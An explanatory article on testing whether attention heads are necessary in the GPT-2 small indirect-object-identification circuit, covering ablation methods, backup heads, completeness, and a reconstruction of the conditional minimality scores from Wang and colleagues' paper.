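# Testing whether a circuit component is necessary by ablating it together with a chosen set of other components

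## Why removing one component at a time can miss what matters

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, often by looking for circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. To check that a component belongs in a circuit, they usually ablate it, replacing its output with an uninformative value, and measure how far performance drops. This check fails when another component can do the same job, because performance then holds up however much the ablated component was contributing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test that avoids this problem by first ablating a chosen set of other components. Its case study was GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers were still using to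 study the problem in 2026.

### Heads, the residual stream and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies in a transformed mix of their information, mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. Every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model converts the final total into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Because the total is a sum, researchers can separate what a head adds to a logit directly from what it adds through later components.

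We can represent a model as a graph M, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. As a loose working definition, a circuit C is a subgraph of M responsible for some behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) note that the circuit researchers find depends on how they define the graph, select edges and measure success. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, and the circuits differed in structure but apparently computed the same thing.

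### The task

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated sentences of this form from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

The main measure of performance, F, is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, averaged over many sentences. The full model scores 3.56. On a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

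### What to put in place of a component

Wang and colleagues measure what a circuit can do alone by ablating every head outside it. They leave the model's other main parts intact: the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The result depends on what replaces the ablated heads' outputs.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of sentences. Averaging keeps what those sentences share and removes what differs between them, so the choice of reference set determines which information is lost.

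For that reason they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", instead of over the task sentences. Every task sentence contains a repeated name, so a head that signals "this name has occurred before" would do so in all of them, and its average would still include that signal. In the replacement sentences, no name repeats and no single name is the right answer, but the grammar is the same. They also computed a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

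Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The effect varies a lot depending on which input is used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts and found that a layer's direct contribution fell to roughly zero only when they averaged over them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend taking the replacement from a deliberately altered prompt, so that the experimenter controls which facts change.

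Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation method can change which circuit researchers recover for the same model and task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) add in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that whether an ablation uses zeros, means or resampled outputs, the amount of signal it removes varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter does not control it.

### The 26 heads

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head is included only at particular token positions, and the included head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

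| Class | Heads | What the class does in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads copied |
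| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the Name Mover Heads when those are ablated |

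The Negative Name Mover Heads seem out of place in a circuit that produces the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would lower the training loss when a prediction is wrong.

### Removing the Name Movers

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. For each head in turn, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on the three-name version of the sentence. For three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, this greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also copy names in general. In a separate check, the input name was among their five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This evidence suggests that the three Name Movers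 supply the answer.

To see whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues then ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the three heads still ablated, heads that had previously favoured the correct name slightly now contributed the most towards it. The Negative Name Movers worked against it less, and one of them, 10.7, now favoured it. From the heads that now helped, they selected eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, and the eight heads behave in different ways. Four behave much like Name Movers even in the intact model, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

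Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads compensated. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads already made a direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the ablation. When they ablated the Name Movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

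### What a zero effect can mean

Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone would have put the Name Movers near the bottom. The backups would also have ranked low, since they contribute little while the Name Movers are working.

When either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one leaves the behaviour intact. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, whose output is on if either input is on. Removing a third component, N, that has nothing to do with the task also changes nothing, so a test that removes one component from an otherwise intact circuit gives the same result for all three. But if B has already been removed, removing A destroys the behaviour, while removing N still has no effect. A component whose removal alone has no effect may therefore be irrelevant, or it may matter but have a working substitute.

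Measuring the intact model more carefully may not show whether a component is a backup or irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, in which case any score computed from those quantities must be the same for both. The real backup heads are only partly dormant, so measurements of the intact model help a little in identifying them. The best intact-model score that Gong and colleagues tried ranked a backup head above another candidate head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing each head's effect before and after ablating the Name Movers raised that to 94%.

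Simply ablating more heads at once doesn't help either. The 5% result came from removing three heads together, and it was misleading because the eight substitutes were still in place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an alternative method, which runs the model on an altered sentence and restores one component's normal output. This reveals both inputs of an OR gate but misses both inputs of an AND gate, where the behaviour needs the two together. Ordinary ablation would have found the AND gate's inputs.

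### Compensation in other models

Wang and colleagues (2022) did not know whether compensation occurred outside their one case, and guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which is strong evidence against that explanation. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of that model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families and also found compensation, though the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the drop caused by the ablation. Compensation therefore probably makes a component's effect look too small more often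 than it hides the effect completely.

Model size also seems to matter. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name on the same task in models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered the whole loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38 logits. This suggests that single removals may be unusually unreliable in GPT-2 small, but one task isn't enough to show that they can be trusted in large models generally.

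Researchers also disagree about what "backup" means. Ahmad and colleagues argue that other components already oppose a component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to the signal's strength, and that ablating the component removes this opposition rather than switching anything on. They tested this mostly on a true-or-false task in newer models, but seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small also fit the description. If they are right, "backup head" is a misleading name for those heads. A zero effect is still ambiguous, because either mechanism preserves the output.

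### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues also measured the faithfulness of their whole circuit, meaning how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. Their measure is the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap for the 26 heads is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

A circuit can do well on this measure even without its substitute components. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version with no Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads, and its gap was 0.1, less than the full circuit's.

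A circuit C is complete if it and the whole model M still behave similarly when researchers remove the same components from both. Formally, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where C \ K means C with K ablated.

This criterion catches missing backups. Ablating the Name Movers makes performance drop sharply in a circuit that lacks the backup heads, but not in the model. Wang and colleagues saw this with the cut-down circuit, which did much worse than the model when they ablated whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they ablated whole classes or random choices of K. But when they searched for sets that would make the circuit and model differ, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this circuit leaves out something that the model uses.

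The completeness test is for finding heads that a circuit is missing. A circuit can also contain heads it does not need, and checking for those means removing its heads one at a time, but other heads may then substitute for the one removed. Removing a backup head has little effect while the Name Mover heads are working, so Wang and colleagues ablated other heads before ablating the one they were testing.

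## What the test computes and what to fix before running it

To test a component v, a researcher picks a set K of other components in the circuit and measures performance twice, first with K ablated and then with both K and v ablated. The size of the change is the minimality score:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The score is how much performance changes when v is removed after K has already been removed. Wang and colleagues count a circuit as minimal if, for every component v in C, some set K drawn from the rest of the circuit gives v a high score. K can differ between components, and it can be empty, which gives the ordinary single-removal test.

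For example, the circuit has two Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Its average logit difference is 2.28 when head 2.2 is ablated and 1.31 when head 4.11 is ablated as well. Head 4.11 therefore scores 0.97 for K = {2.2}, which is 27% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

The score ignores the direction of the change. When 11.10 is already ablated, ablating the other Negative Name Mover Head, 10.7, raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Its score of 0.94 is almost the same as 4.11's, although 4.11 helps with the task and 10.7 works against it. A component can therefore count as "necessary" in this test even if it makes performance worse.

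### Two chains joined by OR

Wang and colleagues explain the criterion with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, running in parallel. Each circuit is serial, meaning it fails if any component is missing. The model gets the answer right if either circuit works.

Suppose that C1 consists of a1 and a2, that C2 consists of b1 and b2, and that F is 1 when at least one chain works and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible sets K for testing a1:

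| K | F with K ablated | F with K and a1 ablated | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b1}, {b2} or {b1, b2} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {a2} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 together with b1, b2 or both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With K empty, a1 scores zero because the second chain still produces the behaviour when a1 is removed. The other three components score zero for the same reason, so a single-removal test would identify none of the four as necessary. Wang and colleagues instead set K = C2, which leaves only the first chain, so removing any part of it destroys the behaviour. Setting K = C1 does the same for the second chain, so all four components pass.

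A larger K isn't always better. Any K that contains a2 breaks a1's chain, so a1 can no longer contribute. K has to disable v's substitutes but leave intact the components v works with. Three of the eight sets meet both conditions here, but if each chain had 13 components, only about one set in 4,096 would.

The combined circuit passes even though C1 alone performs just as well, so "minimal" here doesn't mean "as small as possible". Makou and colleagues instead define minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, calls a circuit exactly minimal when no smaller subset of it still does the task to within a set tolerance, a test the OR circuit would fail.

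### One good K is enough for a pass

Every v must meet the criterion, but it needs only one K with a high score to pass. Showing that v fails requires ruling out every K. In the 26-head circuit, K can be any subset of the other 25 heads, so there are 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible sets per head. The heads share many of the same measurements, so 2^26 = 67,108,864 values of F would cover all of them. But each value is an average over many sentences, and in practice researchers choose K by hand or search for it.

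Trying every subset is feasible only for much smaller circuits. Senthil Kumar retrained models so that each behaviour ran through fewer edges, then tested every subset of edges in each of the 19 resulting circuits with 13 edges or fewer. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets. The matching circuits in the original models had at least 68 edges, with a median of 416, which is too many to test every subset. In 11 of the 19 small circuits, no smaller subset was sufficient. In the worst case, three of a circuit's 12 edges were enough. The same kind of measurements could also settle the conditional test for every edge, because they give performance with and without v for each possible K.

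If v scores zero for every K, removing v doesn't change performance, no matter which other components of the circuit are missing. This is a much stronger finding than a zero in the single-removal test, which covers only the case where all the other components are in place. Measured scores are rarely exactly zero, so in practice v fails the test when every score falls below some cutoff.

It's easy to declare a failure too early. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* examines the criteria with toy models. In one, component A does the task alone, two other components always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, but setting just one of them to zero makes the answer wrong.

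Niels and Iván then add a component, Σ, which sums the two constants before the model adds the result to A's output. They conclude that Σ has a low minimality score because removing it takes away both constants at once and changes nothing. That is true when K is empty, but if K contains only the −1 component, the answer is off by one until Σ is ablated too. Σ therefore passes the test with the highest score possible in this model.

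### The role of K in the completeness test

The completeness test removes the same K from the circuit and the whole model, then compares their performance. The minimality score compares the circuit's performance with K removed to its performance with both K and v removed, so it doesn't use the whole model's performance.

Completeness has to hold for every K, so a single K can disprove it but can't prove it. A component passes the conditional test if at least one K gives it a high minimality score, so a low score for one K doesn't prove that it fails. The large completeness gaps that Wang and colleagues found by searching over K were therefore evidence against their circuit, while a high minimality score found by searching is evidence for the circuit.

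As Niels and Iván point out, the completeness test is the same as the faithfulness test when K is empty. If K is the whole circuit, the test compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" only for this second comparison, so a circuit that is complete in that sense may not be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense.

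### Everything outside the circuit is already ablated

F(C) measures the circuit alone, so the 118 heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit are already ablated when the test begins. The circuit's own heads are also ablated at any token positions where the circuit doesn't include them. The researcher then ablates K and v as well.

A substitute outside the circuit therefore can't compensate for the loss of v. If a researcher had found only C1 in the OR model, each of its components would pass the test with K empty, even though removing any of them from the whole model would change nothing. A test that left the rest of the model running could give a different answer.

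### Nodes, edges and token positions

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier studies ablated parts of models and found that no two used the same settings. They then varied the settings on published circuits, including the 26-head one. They measured faithfulness, not minimality, but both scores depend on F, so their results are a reason to fix the settings before testing any component.

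One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those components receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave 87% faithfulness. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well over 100%. They found this concerning because the edge version is closer to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

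How finely a researcher divides the model can also change the result of the conditional test. In Niels and Iván's toy model without Σ, the −1 and +1 components each pass with K empty, because removing either one makes the answer wrong. If the researcher instead treats the pair as one component, the model's computation is the same, but the combined component always outputs zero and so fails for every K.

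The choice of token positions also affects the score. For the 26-head circuit, Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they ignored the positions that the circuit specifies, but for a circuit that fills in argument names in Python documentation, they got low scores when they respected the specified positions. Because the effect can go either way, a researcher can't correct for it afterwards with a simple rule.

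### The replacement value

Whether a component is necessary can depend entirely on what replaces its output. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries positional information that is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zero destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge. Replacing it with the value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. With this second method, the edge would score zero for every K, so no search could find a set that makes it pass.

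Trained models can be just as sensitive to the choice of replacement values. Senthil Kumar found circuits by replacing each removed edge's value with its value on an altered prompt, then retested some of them with mean ablation. On the Python documentation task, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in two models, while a circuit in a third still scored 0.92. Miller and colleagues compared ablation methods on a task where the model names an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, but resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0% because it pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

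*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, reports that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and that a high score under zero ablation can come from removing heads that were interfering with the task. In the conditional test, ablating K could also remove interference and so change the baseline for measuring v's effect.

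Good scores aren't a sound reason to prefer a method. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to reach with activation patching, which substitutes values from another input, than with mean ablation. But the circuits activation patching produced were "qualitatively unsatisfying", and the published work used mean ablation.

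Some results hold whichever replacement value researchers use. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see sums whose answers are all one too high and continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one reduced accuracy on the shifted answers to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models with zeros and reached the same conclusions when they used means instead.

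In both studies, researchers removed whole groups of components, often with large effects. The conditional test measures one component at a time, and the lowest scores in the 26-head circuit are about 1% of the model's logit difference. Effects that small are probably much more likely to depend on the replacement value.

### The sentences and the measure

The researcher needs to choose two sets of sentences in advance, one for measuring performance and one for computing the averages that replace ablated outputs. Miller and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Its score also rose steadily as they averaged over more three-name sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven of these sentences per template.

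The order of the calculation also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences, then calculated the percentage the circuit recovered. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each sentence first, then averaged, and got substantially higher figures. The percentages for individual sentences varied enormously, with some outliers in the tens of thousands.

Because of this variation, the conditional test can miss a component. F is an average, and the minimality score takes the absolute value only after averaging. A head that helps on half the sentences and does equal harm on the other half would score zero, even though it affects every sentence. Measuring F separately for the two name orders would reveal such a head if its effect depended on the order.

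The choice between logit difference and accuracy also affects what the test can detect. GPT-2 small almost always gives the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one, usually by a wide margin. Ablating a head could shrink that margin noticeably without changing which name has the higher logit. The head would then have a clear score on logit difference and almost none on accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' results give two different logit differences for the intact circuit. Their faithfulness result implies 3.10, but their list of minimality tests starts from 2.62. The gap of 0.48 is larger than 15 of the 26 minimality scores in that list. Because both measurements in a minimality score use the same settings, a constant shift would cancel out, but a change in settings that altered how strongly the heads affect one another would not.

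## Choosing the set K by hand

To choose K by hand, a researcher needs some idea of which components can stand in for the one being tested. This is easy in a toy model. Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a task with two halves. Component A does the first half. B1 does the second half and normally inhibits B2, which takes over if B1 is ablated. The circuit scores 1 if it does both halves and 0.5 if it does only one. A has no substitute, so its K can be empty. B1 and B2 can replace each other, so K is {B2} for B1 and {B1} for B2. With these choices, the circuit scores 0.5 when any of the three components is ablated together with its K.

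No such diagram exists for a trained model. Wang and colleagues chose K using their own account of the circuit, in which heads of the same class do the same job. They published K and both values of F for each of the 26 heads.

### The class rule

By default, "Interpretability in the Wild" sets K to the rest of v's class, where v is the component being tested. For example, when S-Inhibition Head 8.10 is tested, the logit difference is 1.01 with the other three S-Inhibition Heads ablated. Ablating 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24. The score is the drop of 0.77, which is 22% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

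If the heads in a class are interchangeable, any of them could substitute for v, and this K removes them all. It also leaves the other classes running, including the ones that v works with. It treats every member of the class alike, because each head in turn is the last one ablated. All four S-Inhibition tests end with the same heads ablated and the same value of 0.24. The scores differ only because some heads contribute more than others when they are the only ones left in the class. The circuit reaches 1.01 when 8.10 is left but only 0.43 when 7.3 is left.

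The table below starts with the 13 heads that Wang and colleagues tested this way. "Before" is F with K ablated, and "after" is F with both K and the tested head ablated.

| Head | Class | K | Before | After | Score | % of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | Rest of class | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 22 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | Rest of class | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 19 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | Rest of class | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 17 |
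| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | Rest of class | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 5 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | Rest of class | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate Token | Rest of class | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 30 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | Rest of class | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 13 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | Rest of class | 2.28 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 27 |
| 2.2 | Previous Token | Rest of class | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 12 |
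| 5.5 | Induction | Rest of class | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 32 |
| 6.9 | Induction | Rest of class | 1.46 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 14 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | Rest of class | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | Rest of class | 3.27 | 4.07 | 0.80 | 22 |
| 5.9 | Induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.74 | 21 |
| 5.8 | Induction | Both Negative Name Movers | 4.07 | 3.83 | 0.24 | 7 |
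| 9.9 | Name Mover | Empty | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 10.10 | Backup | Name Movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 6 |
| 10.6 | Backup | Name Movers, 10.10 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 | 6 |
| 10.2 | Backup | Name Movers, 10.10, 10.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 10.1 | Backup | Name Movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 3 |
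| 11.2 | Backup | Name Movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 12 |
| 9.7 | Backup | Name Movers, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 11.9 | Backup | "All name movers and negative heads" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 9.0 | Backup | "All name movers and negative heads" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1 |

The class rule accounts for 13 of the 26 heads, or 14 if we include Name Mover 9.6, whose K happens to be the rest of its class, though Wang and colleagues write that the rule gives a reasonable score for most heads and that some need a more careful choice. The other 13 heads, which are lower in the table, also scored much worse, with a median of 0.23 compared with 0.77 for the 13 at the top.

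### Are the heads in a class interchangeable?

No head restores the circuit to its intact value of 2.62 by itself, though some come closer than others, so the heads are not perfect substitutes.

The S-Inhibition Heads look more like four separate contributors. Ablating the whole class reduces the circuit's performance by 2.38, and the four heads' scores add up to 2.26, which is about what we'd expect if each head added its own share. For the Duplicate Token Heads, the three scores add up to 2.81, but ablating all three reduces performance by only 2.02. Their contributions seem to overlap, so one head can partly compensate for the loss of another. The class rule is designed for this situation, and it probably matters more for the Duplicate Token Heads than for the S-Inhibition Heads.

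The rule could also fail if a head's substitutes belong to another class. This is a concern for the Induction Heads and the Duplicate Token Heads, since both signal that "John" has occurred twice. If either class could provide this signal alone, every head in both would score close to zero under the class rule.

The circuit seems to perform well only with both the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads, so it was reasonable to leave one class out of K when testing the other. Ablating the three Duplicate Token Heads lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 0.60, even though all four Induction Heads are still working. Ablating the four Induction Heads lowers it to 0.97, with the Duplicate Token Heads still working.

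### Induction Heads 5.9 and 5.8

Wang and colleagues used the class rule for Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 but not for 5.9 and 5.8. For these two, K consists of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which belong to a class with a different function. Ablating K raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, higher than the full model's. Adding 5.9 to the ablation lowers it to 3.33, and adding 5.8 instead lowers it to 3.83.

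They don't report what heads 5.8 and 5.9 scored under the class rule, but the scores may have been very low. The circuit loses 1.65 when all four Induction Heads are removed. Restoring 5.5 alone recovers 1.15 of that, and restoring 6.9 alone recovers 0.49, for a total of 1.64. Unless the heads overlap, this leaves almost nothing for 5.8 and 5.9 to contribute.

The two heads also behave differently from the rest of their class, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" Induction Heads. Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the word after the first "John", and 5.9 also attends to words before that name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other Induction Heads and the Duplicate Token Heads produce a signal about the position of the first "John", and that the two fuzzy heads amplify it. If so, 5.5 and 6.9 work with the fuzzy heads rather than substitute for them, and ablating 5.5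 and 6.9, as the class rule requires, would remove part of that signal.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues suspect that Duplicate Token Head 0.10 amplifies the same signal, and that head scored 1.06 under the class rule.

They also don't say why they chose the Negative Name Movers, but the structure of the circuit suggests a reason. Ablating an Induction Head weakens the signal that directs the Name Movers to "Mary", so they raise the logit of "Mary" less. The Negative Name Movers probably also lower it less, which would hide some of the damage. Ablating the Negative Name Movers first would make that damage visible.

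K usually removes heads that could do v's job. Here it removes heads that may be masking v's effect, which is sensible but tests something different and makes scores hard to compare even within a class. Head 5.9 scores 0.74 and 6.9 scores 0.49, but this doesn't show that 5.9 matters more, because Wang and colleagues tested one in a circuit that starts at 4.07 and the other in a circuit that starts at 1.46.

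### One removal order for nine heads

The class rule doesn't suit the Backup Name Mover Heads at all, because it would leave all three Name Movers working.

For six of the eight backups, Wang and colleagues describe the ablated heads as "All previous NMs and backup NMs", where NM stands for Name Mover. They don't give the order that "previous" refers to. Their own table doesn't reveal it directly either, because it lists the heads of each class from the highest score to the lowest. But we can reconstruct the order from the values of F, since the "after" value for one head is the "before" value for the next:

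| Step | Head ablated | F afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2.62 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 9.7 | 0.81 |

The nine tests are therefore a single sequence in which Wang and colleagues ablated one head after another without restoring any. A head's score is the absolute value of the change in F at its step (F rises at step 3).

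A head's score now depends on its place in the sequence. If two heads are perfect substitutes, whichever is tested first scores zero and the other gets the full score. The class rule avoids this by testing each head as if it came last.

The nine steps in the actual sequence lower F by 1.81 in total, from 2.62 to 0.81. Any other order of the same nine heads would start and end at the same values, so the order affects only how the 1.81 is divided among them. Wang and colleagues report one of the 362,880 possible orders and don't explain why they chose it.

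Head 9.9 was removed first, so its test is an ordinary single-removal test. It scored 0.36 while the other two Name Movers and all eight backups could still compensate. When 9.7 was removed, only two backups were left. Head 9.7 had a lower score, 0.14, despite having far fewer substitutes, so 9.9 probably matters more. Most comparisons within the sequence are less clear.

The scores also don't match how the backup heads behave in the intact model. Head 10.1 behaves much like a Name Mover there but scores only 0.12. F falls by 0.42 without head 11.2, the largest change for any backup, even though we might expect the circuit to improve, since in the intact model this head attends more to "John" than to "Mary" and mainly raises the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues had already ablated seven other heads by that point, which may have changed how 11.2 behaved. A high score therefore doesn't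 confirm that a head has the role researchers gave it after studying the intact model.

In the experiment that revealed the backups, ablating the three Name Movers lowered the whole model's logit difference by 5%. Ablating them in the first three steps lowers the circuit's by 19%, from 2.62 to 2.11. The model probably has some substitutes that the circuit lacks, because the 2% cutoff for choosing backups excluded heads with smaller effects.

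### The last two backups

Heads 11.9 and 9.0 aren't part of the sequence. For both, Wang and colleagues give the ablated set as "All name movers and negative heads", which could include or exclude the other backups. It almost certainly includes them, because ablating only the three Name Movers leaves the circuit at 2.11, far above the 0.45 at which these tests start. Both tests also end at 0.41, as they would if the same heads were ablated at the end of each.

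On this reading, K contains 12 heads: the three Name Movers, the two Negative Name Movers and the other seven backups. The tested head is the only one left from the three classes that write names directly to the output, so it should be unusually likely to show an effect. But removing it only lowers the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41. This is especially surprising for head 9.0, one of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers.

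Wang and colleagues could have added the two heads as steps 10 and 11 at the end of the sequence. They don't say whether they tried this or what the scores were. The K they reported gives each head a score of 0.04, about 1% of the full model's logit difference, which they accept as nontrivial. Another set might give a higher score, so each head's best possible score is at least 0.04.

### Two values for the intact circuit

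The sequence starts from 2.62, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10. A value of 2.62 would mean the circuit recovers 74% of the full model's performance instead of 87%.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their abstract on the conference's website describes a circuit of 28 heads instead of 26, so the circuit seems to have changed between versions, but this doesn't show that either number came from a different version. A change in settings could also be responsible, since Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score is sensitive to them. The published code, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, has a notebook for the minimality tests, and rerunning it alongside the faithfulness test might explain the difference.

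The discrepancy directly affects only one of the 26 scores, the one for 9.9, which uses the intact circuit's value. Using 3.10 as that value would raise the score from 0.36 to 0.84, but it would also mean subtracting two numbers that may come from different settings. The other 25 scores compare circuits that already have some heads ablated.

The percentages are less reliable. Each is a score divided by 3.56, the full model's logit difference. If the settings used for the table also lower the full model's logit difference, 3.56 is too large and every percentage is too small. This is possible, since Gong and colleagues got only 2.57 for the full model when they repeated the Name Mover experiment.

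### When hand choice is good enough

With K chosen by hand, the whole table needs only 33 different measurements of F, because many tests share them. For instance, the value of F with both Negative Name Movers ablated, 4.07, appears in four rows. Measuring F for every combination of the 26 heads would take more than 67 million measurements.

The results are also easy to interpret. The score of 0.77 for 8.10 is how much difference the head makes when the other S-Inhibition Heads are missing. A score near zero would have been a specific reason to doubt that 8.10 belongs in the class. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets by computer in their completeness test, they usually got mixtures of heads from several classes and couldn't say what those sets meant.

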